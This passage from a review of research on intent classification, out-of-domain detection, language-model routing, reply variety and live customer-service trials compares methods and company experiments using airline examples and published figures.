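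The method's fall is partly arithmetic, because fewer hidden intents leave fewer questions to find, but a longer list of known intents also leaves less empty space between them. The method did much worse than the plain threshold on ordinary requests, with an F1 of 66.3% against 83.7% when three quarters of the intents were known. The researchers blame the small models that sort the accepted messages and say that a team could replace them, but boundaries that shut out ordinary requests would also lower this F1.

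### Asking a language model

A developer can also give a language model the list of intents with one more option, "none of these". Rodrigues and Vas did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on CLINC150. The model caught 85.6% of the out-of-domain questions, compared with 58.1% for the trained classifier, but it classified fewer of the ordinary requests correctly (89.2%, compared with 96.0%).

A company can't tell which method would make fewer mistakes unless it knows what share of its customers' messages are out-of-domain. If 50 messages in 1,000 are out-of-domain, these rates mean about 59 mistakes for the classifier (38 on ordinary requests and 21 misses) and about 110 for the language model (103 and 7). The two methods make equally many mistakes when about one message in five is out-of-domain. The share in CLINC150 is close to that, which is why Rodrigues and Vas found the two nearly tied overall,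 at 89.1% and 88.5%. In Arora and colleagues' test messages from two of Amazon's shopping assistants, 10% and 27% were out-of-domain.

Language models become worse at detecting out-of-domain questions as the list of known intents grows. Arora and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, and the best caught 64% of out-of-domain questions on average. In a controlled experiment, detection worsened as they added intents or made each intent broader, and it worsened more for the language models than for the small classifier. Sali and Toraman found a milder decline in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given only the intents' names, it caught 87.4% of near questions in CLINC150 with 37 known intents and 78.7% with 112.

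The remedy was to give the model a simpler task. The small classifier picks the most likely intent, and GPT-4o judges whether the new message belongs with up to 45 examples of that intent. With 112 intents, this caught 94.9% of out-of-domain messages. Weaker models gained even more. With 75 intents, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 54.8% to 96.5%.

The wording of the instructions then has much the same effect as a threshold. On BANKING77, a neutral prompt caught 62.7% of near questions and a sceptical one 84.0%, but F1 on ordinary requests fell from 93.0% to 89.7%. A prompt that also showed examples from the runner-up intents caught 70.7% with no loss on ordinary requests. Sali and Toraman think that mislabelled examples in BANKING77 hold every method back. On messages from a real bank assistant, the neutral prompt had barely better recall than the plain threshold (84.6% against 81.7%),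 but it raised F1 on ordinary requests from 74.7% to 87.3%, so its main benefit was fewer mistakes on requests the bank could serve.

A model can also look safe because it rejects nearly everything. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on sending each message to a law, finance or healthcare service, or rejecting it. The messages to reject were general web questions, machine-learning questions and abusive posts, so most were far from the three subjects. Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rejected 99.97% of them but sent only 18% of the valid questions to the right service. IBM's Granite 4 Tiny rejected 99.75% and routed 37% of the valid questions correctly.

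The researchers think such models often recognised the subject but did not reliably produce one of the four permitted labels. Worked examples in the prompt raised Granite's 37% to 95%, but its rejection rate fell to 67%. Google's larger Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 97% and 95% on the same two measures without any examples, so the trade-off is less harsh for a capable model, at least with three broad subjects.

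### Sending on only the doubtful messages

Sali and Toraman's method still calls the language model for every message. Two-stage routing avoids this by having the small classifier handle the easy messages and pass only the uncertain ones to the language model. The result depends heavily on how the program measures uncertainty, because a single pass through the classifier gives only the shares, which can be high even when the message is not a good match.

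Arora and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step, so that the network can't depend on any one part. Engineers normally stop using it once training ends, and the classifier then gives the same message the same scores every time. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the message through several times, and look at how much the results differ. Each run uses a different partial network, and these networks should agree about a familiar message and disagree about a strange one. Gal and Ghahramani argued that the spread approximates a Bayesian calculation, which would weigh many possible versions of the network by how well each one fits the training data.

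In the airline example, five passes over message A might score "change flight" at 0.94, 0.92, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94, with a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Five passes over message B might score "add a bag" at 0.68, 0.37, 0.76, 0.31 and 0.63, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 on the mean would accept B, but a rule that sends any message with a standard deviation above 0.10 to the language model would send B there.

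Arora and colleagues used a cruder rule that counts how many different intents rank first across the passes. A message goes to the language model if this count is more than one but less than half the number of passes. (Their appendix joins the two conditions with "or", which would send every message to the language model, so they presumably meant "and".) They added the upper limit for stability, but with five passes it means that a message with three different top intents stays with the classifier, although the classifier is less certain about it than about a message with two, which goes to the language model.

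The results were good for 2024. Claude 3 Haiku alone had an average F1 score of 0.760 on five of the collections and took 2.3 seconds per message. Routing with twenty passes scored 0.740 and took 1.3 seconds. With Mistral Large, routing cut the delay by more than half, again with a loss of about 2 points. On all six collections, including one in which the test messages came from a different source than the training sentences, the gap was about 4 points. The twenty passes ran one after another at about 0.03 seconds each, so they account for nearly half of the 1.3 seconds. The remaining time implies that the classifier sent a little under a third of the messages to the language model.

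Dropout may not detect the messages that differ most from the training data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted networks to simple curves and left a gap in the training data. Two fully Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of the dropout predictions stayed about the same everywhere. Combining networks trained from different random starting points also made the spread grow in the gap. An insulin question falls in such a gap. However, fitting curves is very different from sorting customers' messages, and Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anybody rejects dropout.

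In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) use separately trained networks in this way. They trained BERT five times on ten examples per intent and passed a message to a language model when the five copies' scores had a standard deviation above roughly 0.1. They also shortened the list of intents the language model chose from, keeping the most likely ones until their probabilities added up to 0.85. The short list contained the right intent a little over 90% of the time, so in nearly one case in ten the language model could not choose correctly.

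The team tested this on conversations among three or more people. With a hospital's receptionist robot, which had eight intents, BERT alone got 56% of messages right, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 alone got 79%, and the combination got 82%. F1 on out-of-domain messages rose from 41% for BERT to 45% for the combination. This test had only 160 messages, so differences of a few points mean little. On dialogue from television shows, with 30 intents, the same F1 fell from 49% to 29%, because the language model assigned an intent to messages for which BERT's confidence was rightly low. Even people scored only 63% there. Routing cut the delay by more than 40% with the two models timed, for example from 4.0 to 2.2 seconds with Llama 3.

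Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, started from an intent classifier that handles tens of thousands of real interactions a day. A program learns representative points from the training messages, tries to rebuild each new message as a mixture of them, and uses the distance between the message and its reconstruction as the uncertainty score. If the score is above a threshold, the classifier's three most likely intents go to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which picks one or answers that none fits.

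The team trained Llama for this without any real out-of-domain questions, by teaching it to answer "none" when shown an ordinary message with three wrong intents. On 6,492 real messages with 42 intents, about the size of the airline's list, this training raised recall from 40% to 70% when Llama handled every message. Precision was 51%, so about half of the messages it rejected were ordinary requests.

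### What moving the threshold costs

The delay in two-stage routing follows from a short sum. Suppose the airline's classifier takes 0.1 seconds, the language model takes 1.5 seconds, and the classifier passes on 30% of messages. Then the average delay is:

0.1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55 seconds

The 0.55-second wait is an average. Seven in ten customers get a decision in 0.1 seconds, and the other three wait 1.6 seconds. When Rodrigues and Vas timed Claude Haiku, one call in twenty took about 1.8 seconds or more. They take half a second as the limit for comfortable conversation, so the slow cases matter most on the telephone. The cost is small, at 25 cents per thousand messages. Speed also depends on the model. The small models that Šléher and colleagues ran on their own machine answered in 0.02 to 0.05 seconds, and in at most 0.28 seconds with longer prompts.

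Suppose the airline changes its confidence threshold, and that 100 of 1,000 messages are out-of-domain. The language model recognises 80% of the out-of-domain questions it receives and wrongly rejects 10% of the ordinary requests.

| Threshold | Out-of-domain questions passed on | Ordinary requests passed on | Average delay | Out-of-domain questions missed | Ordinary requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
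| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0.25 s | 60 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 220 | 0.55 s | 36 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 510 | 1.00 s | 28 | 51 |
| Pass on everything | 100 | 900 | 1.60 s | 20 | 90 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 prevents 24 misses and adds 0.30 seconds. Raising it again to 0.9 prevents only 8 more and adds another 0.45 seconds, because most of the extra messages are ordinary requests that the classifier had matched correctly.

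Zaera and colleagues found a similar levelling-off in practice. On three public collections, their average F1 score rose from 0.722 to 0.752 and 0.761 as they passed more messages to the language model, then fell to 0.757 when they passed on everything. Between 2% and 4% of out-of-domain questions never reached the language model at the strictest setting, and between 16% and 30% at the loosest. The language model's quality also matters. Without the special training, the score on their own 6,492 messages fell from 0.831 at the loosest setting to 0.748 when Llama handled everything.

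The best threshold for the airline depends on what the language model does with the messages it receives. If it only names an intent, most of the 220 ordinary requests it receives at a threshold of 0.7 go back to the flows after a delay, and 22 are needlessly rejected. If the model instead replaces the fallback and writes its own replies, all 220 customers get an answer that nobody has approved, even though the airline had already programmed a response to their request.

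## Does a language model make the conversation broader and more varied?

When a customer's message reaches the language model, the assistant should have a useful reply to more of what people say. It should also handle more ways of saying it and repeat itself less. Researchers have mostly tested breadth and variety in separate experiments, and the case for breadth is stronger.

### More requests get an answer

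Better understanding would have kept about seven times as many of the smartwatch messages described earlier out of the fallback as adding new subjects would have. This suggests that most of the gain in breadth comes from better understanding. An airline assistant with 40 intents probably gets a larger share of questions like the one about insulin than the watch did, because the watch could already search for general knowledge.

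Controlled tests seldom count useful replies across everything people say. Most check whether a model can complete tasks it was not specially trained for, which is a fair stand-in for requests nobody programmed. *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (Hudeček and Dušek, 2023) tested five models this way, including an early ChatGPT, on MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 written conversations about topics such as hotels, restaurants and trains. At each turn, the model listed the details the customer had just given or changed, a program used them to search the database, and the model wrote a reply from the results.

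ChatGPT was the best of the five, but it often made mistakes in tracking details. With only a description of the task, it had every detail right at 13% of turns. Two worked examples raised this to 27%, against 60% for the best system trained on such conversations. With the examples, it completed 44% of the conversations successfully, against 82% for a trained system. This rose to 68% when it was given the correct details at every turn, so tracking errors explain much of the gap.

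ChatGPT did better when people could clarify their requests or correct it. Annotators held 25 conversations with it, and 76% succeeded, with about one clarification or correction in each. But the annotators were language specialists, and customers can correct only the mistakes they notice. The researchers also read about 20 failed conversations per model. In 10 to 20% of them, the model had invented something, such as a place that was not in the database.

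*Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's success rate on MultiWOZ was about 30 points higher when given a schema, an explicit description of the task, than when given example conversations. With the schema, it was competitive with systems trained on about 8,400 conversations. An airline may therefore be able to add a new task just by describing it.

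Newer models still lose track, especially when customers change their minds. A programmed assistant keeps one value per slot and overwrites it. A language model works from the whole transcript, so if a customer changes a booking from Friday to Saturday, both days still appear. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight open models and found that the old value continues to influence the model. Four turns after a change, four of the models depended more on the customer's original statement than on the correction, and the other four depended on both about equally. Dokme and Heck also wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue about which of two values now applied. The weakest model got both conversations in a pair right 3% of the time, and the largest version of Meta's Llama did so 72% of the time.

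The proposed remedy partly restores the old record of slots. A small program estimates from the model's internal signals which slots are active and corrects the database query before it runs. Across five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 32% to 62%, and task success from 27% to 37%.

Models complete fewer requests as a conversation gets longer, even when the user doesn't change their mind. *ToolTurns* (2026) gave nine models an opening request and two follow-ups, and all nine got worse as the conversation went on. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini completed 65.2% of the opening requests and 50.3% of the last ones, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 65.2% to 49.0%. Most of the nine are not among the strongest models of late 2026, but a company that answers millions of messages has good reason to choose a cheaper model.

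### Should the model name the intent first?

An assistant that lets a language model write replies could still identify the customer's intent first and pass it to the model as a hint. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this improves the reply. The direct version gave the model only the customer's message, while the intent-first version put a label such as "[Intent: Account Recovery]" in front of it.

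The experiments used two datasets. BiToD has more than 7,000 conversations in English and Chinese about hotels, restaurants and similar services. Bitext has 26,872 synthetic customer-service questions with example answers, sorted into 27 intents. GPT-4o wrote replies without further training, while T5, a small Google model, was first trained on the datasets. The user's intent came from the dataset's own labels, GPT-4o or a trained BERT classifier. The main measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with a reference reply and gives 1 for a perfect match.

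| Source of the intent | Writer of the reply | Intents correct | BERTScore, BiToD | BERTScore, Bitext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dataset labels | GPT-4o | – | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 85% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Trained BERT | GPT-4o | 98–99% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| None | Trained T5 | – | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Trained BERT | Trained T5 | 98–99% | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Giving the model the intent label raised the score by about 0.01 at most, even when the label was always correct. The trained T5 scored about 0.06 higher than GPT-4o, but some of that lead may come from having learned the style of the reference replies. Either model might serve a customer equally well.

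The researchers conclude more than these numbers support. They write that intent recognition "consistently" gives better replies, while in the abstract they write of challenging conventional assumptions. They mention human ratings and task success but report neither. One word-overlap score is about ten times its neighbours and looks like a misprint. The messages also came from datasets that label each one with an intent, so the experiment can't show how either version would handle the insulin question. It does suggest that a company shouldn't keep intents in the hope of better-written replies.

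### Measuring variety

To measure variety, researchers collect several replies to the same message and compare them. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) defines the simplest score as the number of different word sequences divided by the total number of sequences. Distinct-1 counts single words, and Distinct-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Suppose the airline's assistant has moved a flight and says "Your flight is on Friday." The table shows the scores for that reply paired with each of three other replies.

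| Other reply | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Your flight is on Friday" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "You now leave on Friday" | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| "We cancelled your bag today" | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The false reply gets the highest score because a correct confirmation has to mention Friday, while a wrong one can use any words. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found something similar in real tests on reasoning problems, where much of the variety in models' attempts came from wrong ones, particularly in models not trained to follow instructions.

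A small change in the method can also hide repetition. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses the same Distinct scores but deletes exact duplicates first. An assistant that always gave the same sentence would then have only one reply to score, and if no word in it was repeated, it would score a perfect 1.

Self-BLEU measures how much each reply shares word sequences with the others, so a low score means more varied wording. Self-BERTScore compares the replies' meaning in the same way. An airline that rewords its confirmations would want a low Self-BLEU and a high Self-BERTScore, because the wording should vary without changing the message.

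People can also judge variety directly. For *Generating Multiple Diverse Responses for Short-Text Conversation* (2018), three annotators read three replies to each message, counted how many were fundamentally different, and rated quality separately. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people whether pairs of replies differed in a way that mattered. The correlation between their verdicts and a word-overlap score was 0.63, but only 0.25 for questions with one correct answer, where two replies can share few words and still give the same fact. Language models given a definition of a meaningful difference for each type of task agreed with people much better, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94.

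Replies can become more varied without becoming less accurate. Earlier researchers had found that more varied replies tended to be less relevant, but *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) reports a way of increasing variety that left relevance almost unchanged. In *Diversifying Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation with Prototype Guided Paraphrasing*, Lippe, Ren and colleagues (2020) trained a network to reword prepared task replies while crossing each slot, such as a date or flight number, off a list as it used it. Replies in the training data ended only when the list was empty, so the network learned to include every slot. Human judges found the results more varied and no worse in quality. The list protects the slots, but the words around them can still change the meaning.

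### Small talk in task conversations

Before ChatGPT, researchers who wanted livelier assistants mostly tried adding small talk. Sun, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Adding Chit-Chat to Enhance Task-Oriented Dialogues*, had language models write remarks to add to the assistant's lines in 23,800 existing conversations. In an early check, only about one remark in ten was suitable. After a program filtered the remarks, paid workers rejected 58.6% of those left. One rejected remark was "I would stay at Arlo NoMad if I were you", in a conversation about San Diego hotels that had never mentioned the place.

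Judges then compared the conversations with and without the approved remarks. In the MultiWOZ conversations, they preferred the version with small talk 87 to 90% of the time, depending on whether they were asked which seemed more engaging, interesting, knowledgeable or human. In the larger collection, small talk worked best in 20 to 30% of the assistant's turns. Models trained to add small talk tracked the customer's goals about as accurately as before.

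The judges read other people's conversations and were not trying to book a hotel themselves. Their answers to the four questions also favoured the same conversation 84.4% of the time, so the questions seem to measure one general impression. That would explain why judges found the chattier assistant more knowledgeable, although both assistants were carrying out the same task.

*Fusing Task-oriented and Open-domain Dialogues in Conversational Agents* (Young, Xing and colleagues, 2021) introduces a harder test called FusedChat. For it, 113 students wrote about 60,000 turns of small talk before or after the tasks in 10,438 MultiWOZ conversations. In some conversations, the customer mentions Cambridge while chatting and later refers to it only as "there", so the assistant has to take a slot value from the small talk.

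A classifier distinguished small talk from task requests 99.5% of the time. But when small talk came first, a single model handling both completed 56.9% of tasks and a pair of specialised models completed 60.0%, compared with 64.3% for a similar system on the original conversations. Human raters found only about half of the models' small talk sensible. Today's models chat far better, but the lower success rates are an early sign that a more open conversation makes it harder to pick out the details that matter.

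The preference for small talk may have had little to do with variety. In *Enhancing Task-Oriented Dialogues with Chitchat*, Stricker and Paroubek (2023) measured the entropy of the replies, which is high when many word sequences occur about equally often and low when a few dominate. The FusedChat additions multiplied the entropy of three-word sequences by about 1.89, while the additions by Sun and colleagues, which judges had liked so much, multiplied it by only 1.02. The latter's most distinctive words included "great", "good" and "enjoy", and Stricker and Paroubek suspect that people were responding to the cheerful tone.

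### Do customers want variety?

The usual argument for variety is that repetition drives people away. *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World* (Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about health-counselling chatbots, which users may talk to for weeks. It proposes a system that chooses between replies written by experts and replies written by a language model, but does not test it on users. *Evaluating Voice Skills by Design Guidelines Using an Automatic Voice Crawler* (2019) reports that only 19 of 96 apps for Amazon's Alexa varied their goodbyes, and treats the lack of variety in the rest as a flaw. Its example of good practice is an allergy-medicine app with three goodbyes, all of them long and containing an advertisement, though many users would presumably prefer a short reply such as "OK".

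An experiment at Apple is more directly relevant to routine requests. In *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues, 2019), 20 people made the same requests to a terse assistant and a chatty one, both controlled by a hidden experimenter. When asked about the next meeting, the terse assistant answered "2 P.M." and the chatty one answered "It looks like you have your next meeting after lunch at 2 P.M."

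Overall, 70% of participants preferred the chatty assistant. The choice of style made a significant difference for directions, weather and web searches, but not for timers, alarms and calendars (p = 0.79) or facts (p = 0.12). With 20 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest preference. Participants also trusted the assistant more after it had matched its chattiness to their own, but everyone tried that version last, so familiarity may have increased their trust. Chattiness is a matter of length and tone, and the assistant's replies did not vary from one participant to the next.

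Adapting a chatbot's tone to users' feelings can raise their trust without solving more of their problems. Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, assigned 30 friends and relatives an imaginary computer problem and a mood. Fourteen talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that adapted its tone to their feelings, and sixteen to one instructed to stay stoic. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.14 for the adaptive version and 3.13 for the stoic one, and participants also rated the adaptive version as more knowledgeable and more capable. Overall, 67% of participants said their problem was resolved, with no significant difference between the groups.

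This was a small class project with invented problems, so field experiments with real customers are a better guide to whether problems get resolved. But the pattern is a little worrying for a company whose assistant sometimes makes things up, because customers may be less likely to check its answers if it is warm.

A similar gap between conversation quality and task completion appears in *ToolTurns*. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest of the nine models on a weighted rubric for conversation quality but was second-worst at completing the tasks. Across all nine, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23.

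People also seem to accept formulaic replies if they like them. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to people seeking support on Reddit. Raters found the language models' replies more empathic than those of human writers with a background in psychology. About nine in ten of the models' replies followed one pattern, restating and validating the person's feelings and then giving advice or information, compared with 61% of the human replies. So a language model can vary its words a great deal while giving everyone much the same reply, and a reader who sees only one reply cannot notice this.

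Repetition within a conversation is easier to notice. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) examined 69 conversations in which a model offered support. The more the model reused the same tactics from turn to turn, the less users wanted to use it again (a correlation of −0.29). Repetition was not significantly linked to whether users felt they had succeeded, how engaged they were or how positive they found the exchange. One significant result out of four is weak evidence, and findings about emotional support may not apply to tasks such as changing a flight.

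In *Graphing the Everyday* (2026), participants described their daily routines to a voice agent that used a language model, and many praised how natural it sounded. But the agent asked one participant the same question "about 3 times" after they had already given a fixed schedule, and they felt that it did not understand. Rewording the question would not have helped, because the participant had already answered it.

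None of these experiments compared fixed and reworded replies to the same routine request over many days. Until one does, the safer choice for a timer, a balance or a flight confirmation is one short, fixed sentence. Jain and colleagues also want no variation in answers to questions that have a single correct answer. A fixed sentence is easier to check at a glance, since the customer knows where the date will be, and somebody who flies twice a year would hardly notice a change of wording. The airline has more to gain by varying its reply when a customer has just rephrased a question, because repeating the same apology doesn't tell them what to try next.

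## Are customers better served in live use?

Test sets and volunteers can show what a language model is able to do, but real customers have problems to solve and can give up at any moment. Several companies have therefore run live experiments that randomly assign customers, conversations or workers to one of two versions of a service. The results range from large gains to clear losses, partly because some experiments compare a language model with the programmed assistant it replaces, and others with an earlier language model, human workers or no service at all.

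### What the containment rate leaves out

Many of these experiments report the containment rate, which is the share of conversations that never reach a person. Companies also call it the automation rate or the self-service rate. It is easy to measure and closely tied to staff costs, but it doesn't distinguish customers who got an answer from those who gave up.

Suppose the airline replaces its assistant and compares 1,000 conversations before and after:

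| Outcome | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant solves the problem | 500 | 560 |
| The customer gives up | 100 | 190 |
| A person takes over and solves the problem | 400 | 250 |

The containment rate rises from 60% to 75%, but the number of customers whose problems are solved falls from 900 to 810. False answers also raise the rate. A customer wrongly told that the airline has refrigerated lockers leaves the chat satisfied, perhaps after rating it highly, and learns the truth at the airport. A company can raise the rate by making its staff hard to reach, a practice some laws restrict.

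How a company counts automated sessions also matters. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the technology company T-Tech in which a session counts as automated if the customer stops replying and a time limit passes. If the customer writes again later, that counts as a new session. This is often fair, since many people leave without saying goodbye, but the count can't separate them from people who lost patience.

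Satisfaction scores have the opposite weakness, because a company can improve them by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff, as Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, an account of the assistants at the digital bank Nubank. Counting repeat contacts identifies some of the customers who gave up, and expert reviewers can catch false answers that customers believed. An experiment that reports only containment therefore leaves out most of what customers would care about.

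### Against the older assistant

T-Tech also ran the most informative comparison with an intent-based assistant, for a referral programme that pays customers a bonus for bringing in friends. The old assistant had 29 intents and 20 scripted scenarios. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model that replaced it, which searches the programme's rules, looks up the customer's applications, and then answers, asks a question or passes the customer to a person. The team had trained it to state only what its sources supported. For eight days, the company randomly assigned customers to one assistant or the other, and each handled about 17,600 conversations.

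| Measure | Intent-based assistant | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers who made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customers who made contact again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Staff time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |

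Repeat contacts fell while containment rose, so the gain is unlikely to come from customers giving up. Reviewers who didn't know which assistant they were judging found that the old one's most common error was taking an action unrelated to what the customer needed, much like quoting a suitcase price to someone who wants the Friday flight. This happened in 17.1% of the old assistant's conversations and 1.5% of the model's.

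Customers did not report being happier. Satisfaction fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance, and only about one conversation in ten received a score. The share of conversations that reached a person fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but average staff time across all conversations fell by only 34%. If the conversations that never reached a person took no staff time, the others took about 300 seconds each before the change and 375 after it, presumably because the easy ones no longer reached the staff.

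Some of the improvement may have come from better documents. Before the trial, the company checked its written rules against 8,680 factual claims from staff replies and filled many of the gaps, and the trial tested all the changes together. The model also could not change anything in a customer's account. After the launch, reviewers recorded errors in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, a somewhat higher rate than in the trial, though the mix of customers may have changed.

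Stoianov and colleagues also found that replies that look more helpful don't necessarily work better. They trained one version of the model to follow the templates that staff used. In offline tests, the judge preferred this version's replies to the final version's in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. In a separate live trial, the template version contained 78.6% of conversations, compared with 84.4% for the final version. Reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of the template version's conversations and 0.9% of the final version's.

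The choice of comparison can more than double the apparent benefit. Borovkov and colleagues' system learned to operate the staff's software by copying their clicks and messages. A second model scores each important step, and a person takes over when the score is low. Compared with staff working without automation, the system cut staff's active time per customer by 39%. Compared with an existing chatbot that used intents and scripted steps, it cut that time by 16%, in a trial with about 77,000 customers on each side. Blind reviewers found no significant difference in correctness in either trial. An airline that already has an assistant should expect a reduction closer to 16%.

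*AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (Peng, Swiatek and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial, run inside Microsoft in 2023, that compared two assistants for developers with login and access problems. The older one led users through menus to links. The newer one used OpenAI's GPT models to answer typed questions from the same documents. When users engaged with the assistant, 17.1% of sessions with the older one ended in a request for an engineer, compared with 7.9% with the newer one. GPT-3.5 did about as well as the larger GPT-4, at a small fraction of the cost per question.

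Peng and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right or whether the users got their access. A developer who received a plausible but useless answer and then asked a colleague would count as a success. The study also defined engagement differently for the two groups. Users of the older assistant only had to try one of its functions, while users of the newer one had to ask a question and get a reply.

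*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the British bank NatWest that asks about a suspicious payment and sorts the case as fraud, a scam or a dispute, so that it reaches the right team. The study compared it with an older phone-menu system in about 3,000 scenarios. Language models played the customers, using transcripts of real phone calls and transaction records. The assistant's accuracy was 20.0 to 30.6% higher than the older system's, depending on the model behind it. When the bank's specialists tested the assistant, the gain was 16.0%. A simulated customer with the case file to hand probably gives clearer answers than somebody who has just lost their savings, so even the lower figure may be optimistic.

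None of these trials tested the design the airline is most likely to consider, in which the programmed flows stay and a language model handles the rest. There seems to be no public randomised comparison of an intent-based assistant with a hybrid built on top of it. T-Tech's referral trial is reasonable evidence that a model can answer questions better than a list of intents, but it provides little evidence about whether a model should change bookings.

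### Against an earlier model, or nothing

Many of the largest published gains are improvements on a company's own previous language model. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues tested successive versions of an agent for customers whose bank card had not arrived. The first could only search documents and pass the customer to a person. Later versions could also track the delivery and order a replacement. The best versions raised the share of customers served without a person by 29 points and the net promoter score (the share of customers who would recommend a service minus the share who would not) by 37 points. Since the first version also used a language model, these gains came from better instructions and from tools that let the agent resolve the problem itself.

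Five such agents scored between 1.1 and 23.6 points below human experts, with the widest gap in debt management. The comparison probably favors the agents, because people receive the cases that the agents hand over.

What an assistant writes can be a poor guide to what customers do, as a small live test at Airbnb suggests. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant in which one model used to both decide what to do and write the reply. Airbnb gave the decisions to one model and the writing to a smaller one. In the test, replies that made or offered a transfer to a person became less common, with one kind falling from 5.6% to 3.1% of replies and the other from 9.6% to 2.5%. But about as many customers reached a person as before. The share who solved their problem without one rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the test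 was so small that the true change could be anything from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied a large international online retailer that had too few staff to answer questions before a purchase. For two months in 2023, about a third of 44,614 customers who asked such a question got an automatic notice that no customer service was available, and the rest got a chatbot based on a language model. Sales were 16.3% higher in the chatbot group, though any working service looks good compared with none. The gain came from more people buying, not from larger orders, and product returns and ratings did not get worse.

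The same retailer also tried generative models in several other areas where it already had an existing system. Better handling of search queries and fuller product descriptions raised sales by 2 to 3%, but the advertising experiments had no detectable effect. The retailer didn't share the chatbot's conversations, so Fang and colleagues could not check whether its answers were true. One team member worked for the retailer during the project, and two others consulted for it.

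*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a similar gain from Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's own company. The trial covered 100 websites, and on the 85 that sold goods or travel, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with the agent than without it. On 20 sites that also had human staff in the chat window, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo bought something, against 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Javo's cost per conversation was 1.8% of the human staff's. This second comparison is weaker, because visitors chose whether to chat, and different people may have done so in each group. Selling is also an easier test than support, because a shopper who gets a poor answer can go elsewhere, while an airline's customer has already paid.

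### Against human workers

The most detailed comparison with people comes from Taobao, the main online marketplace of China's Alibaba. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed an experiment that the company ran in August 2024 with a model that is now old. A rule-based chatbot already dealt with Taobao's customers first and passed on whatever it could not resolve. In the experiment, a language model replaced the people who received those customers, so the results do not show whether the model was better than the chatbot.

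Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the model and left the other 345 to work as before. The two groups handled 680,676 chats in the two weeks before the change and the 17 days after it. The model took only chats about standardised problems, many of them about payments. Such chats made up 5.8% of the total, and workers still handled the rest themselves. The model identified the issue from order records and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions, and applied the same written procedures workers used. A worker could watch the chat and take it over at any time.

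Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the first period to the second. Customers rated chats from 1 to 5, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

| Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the model | 16.8% shorter | No significant change (+2.3 points) | 0.41 lower |
| All others | 1.8% shorter | No significant change (+0.2 points) | 0.09 higher |
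| All chats together | 3.2% shorter | No significant change (+0.3 points) | No significant change (+0.06) |

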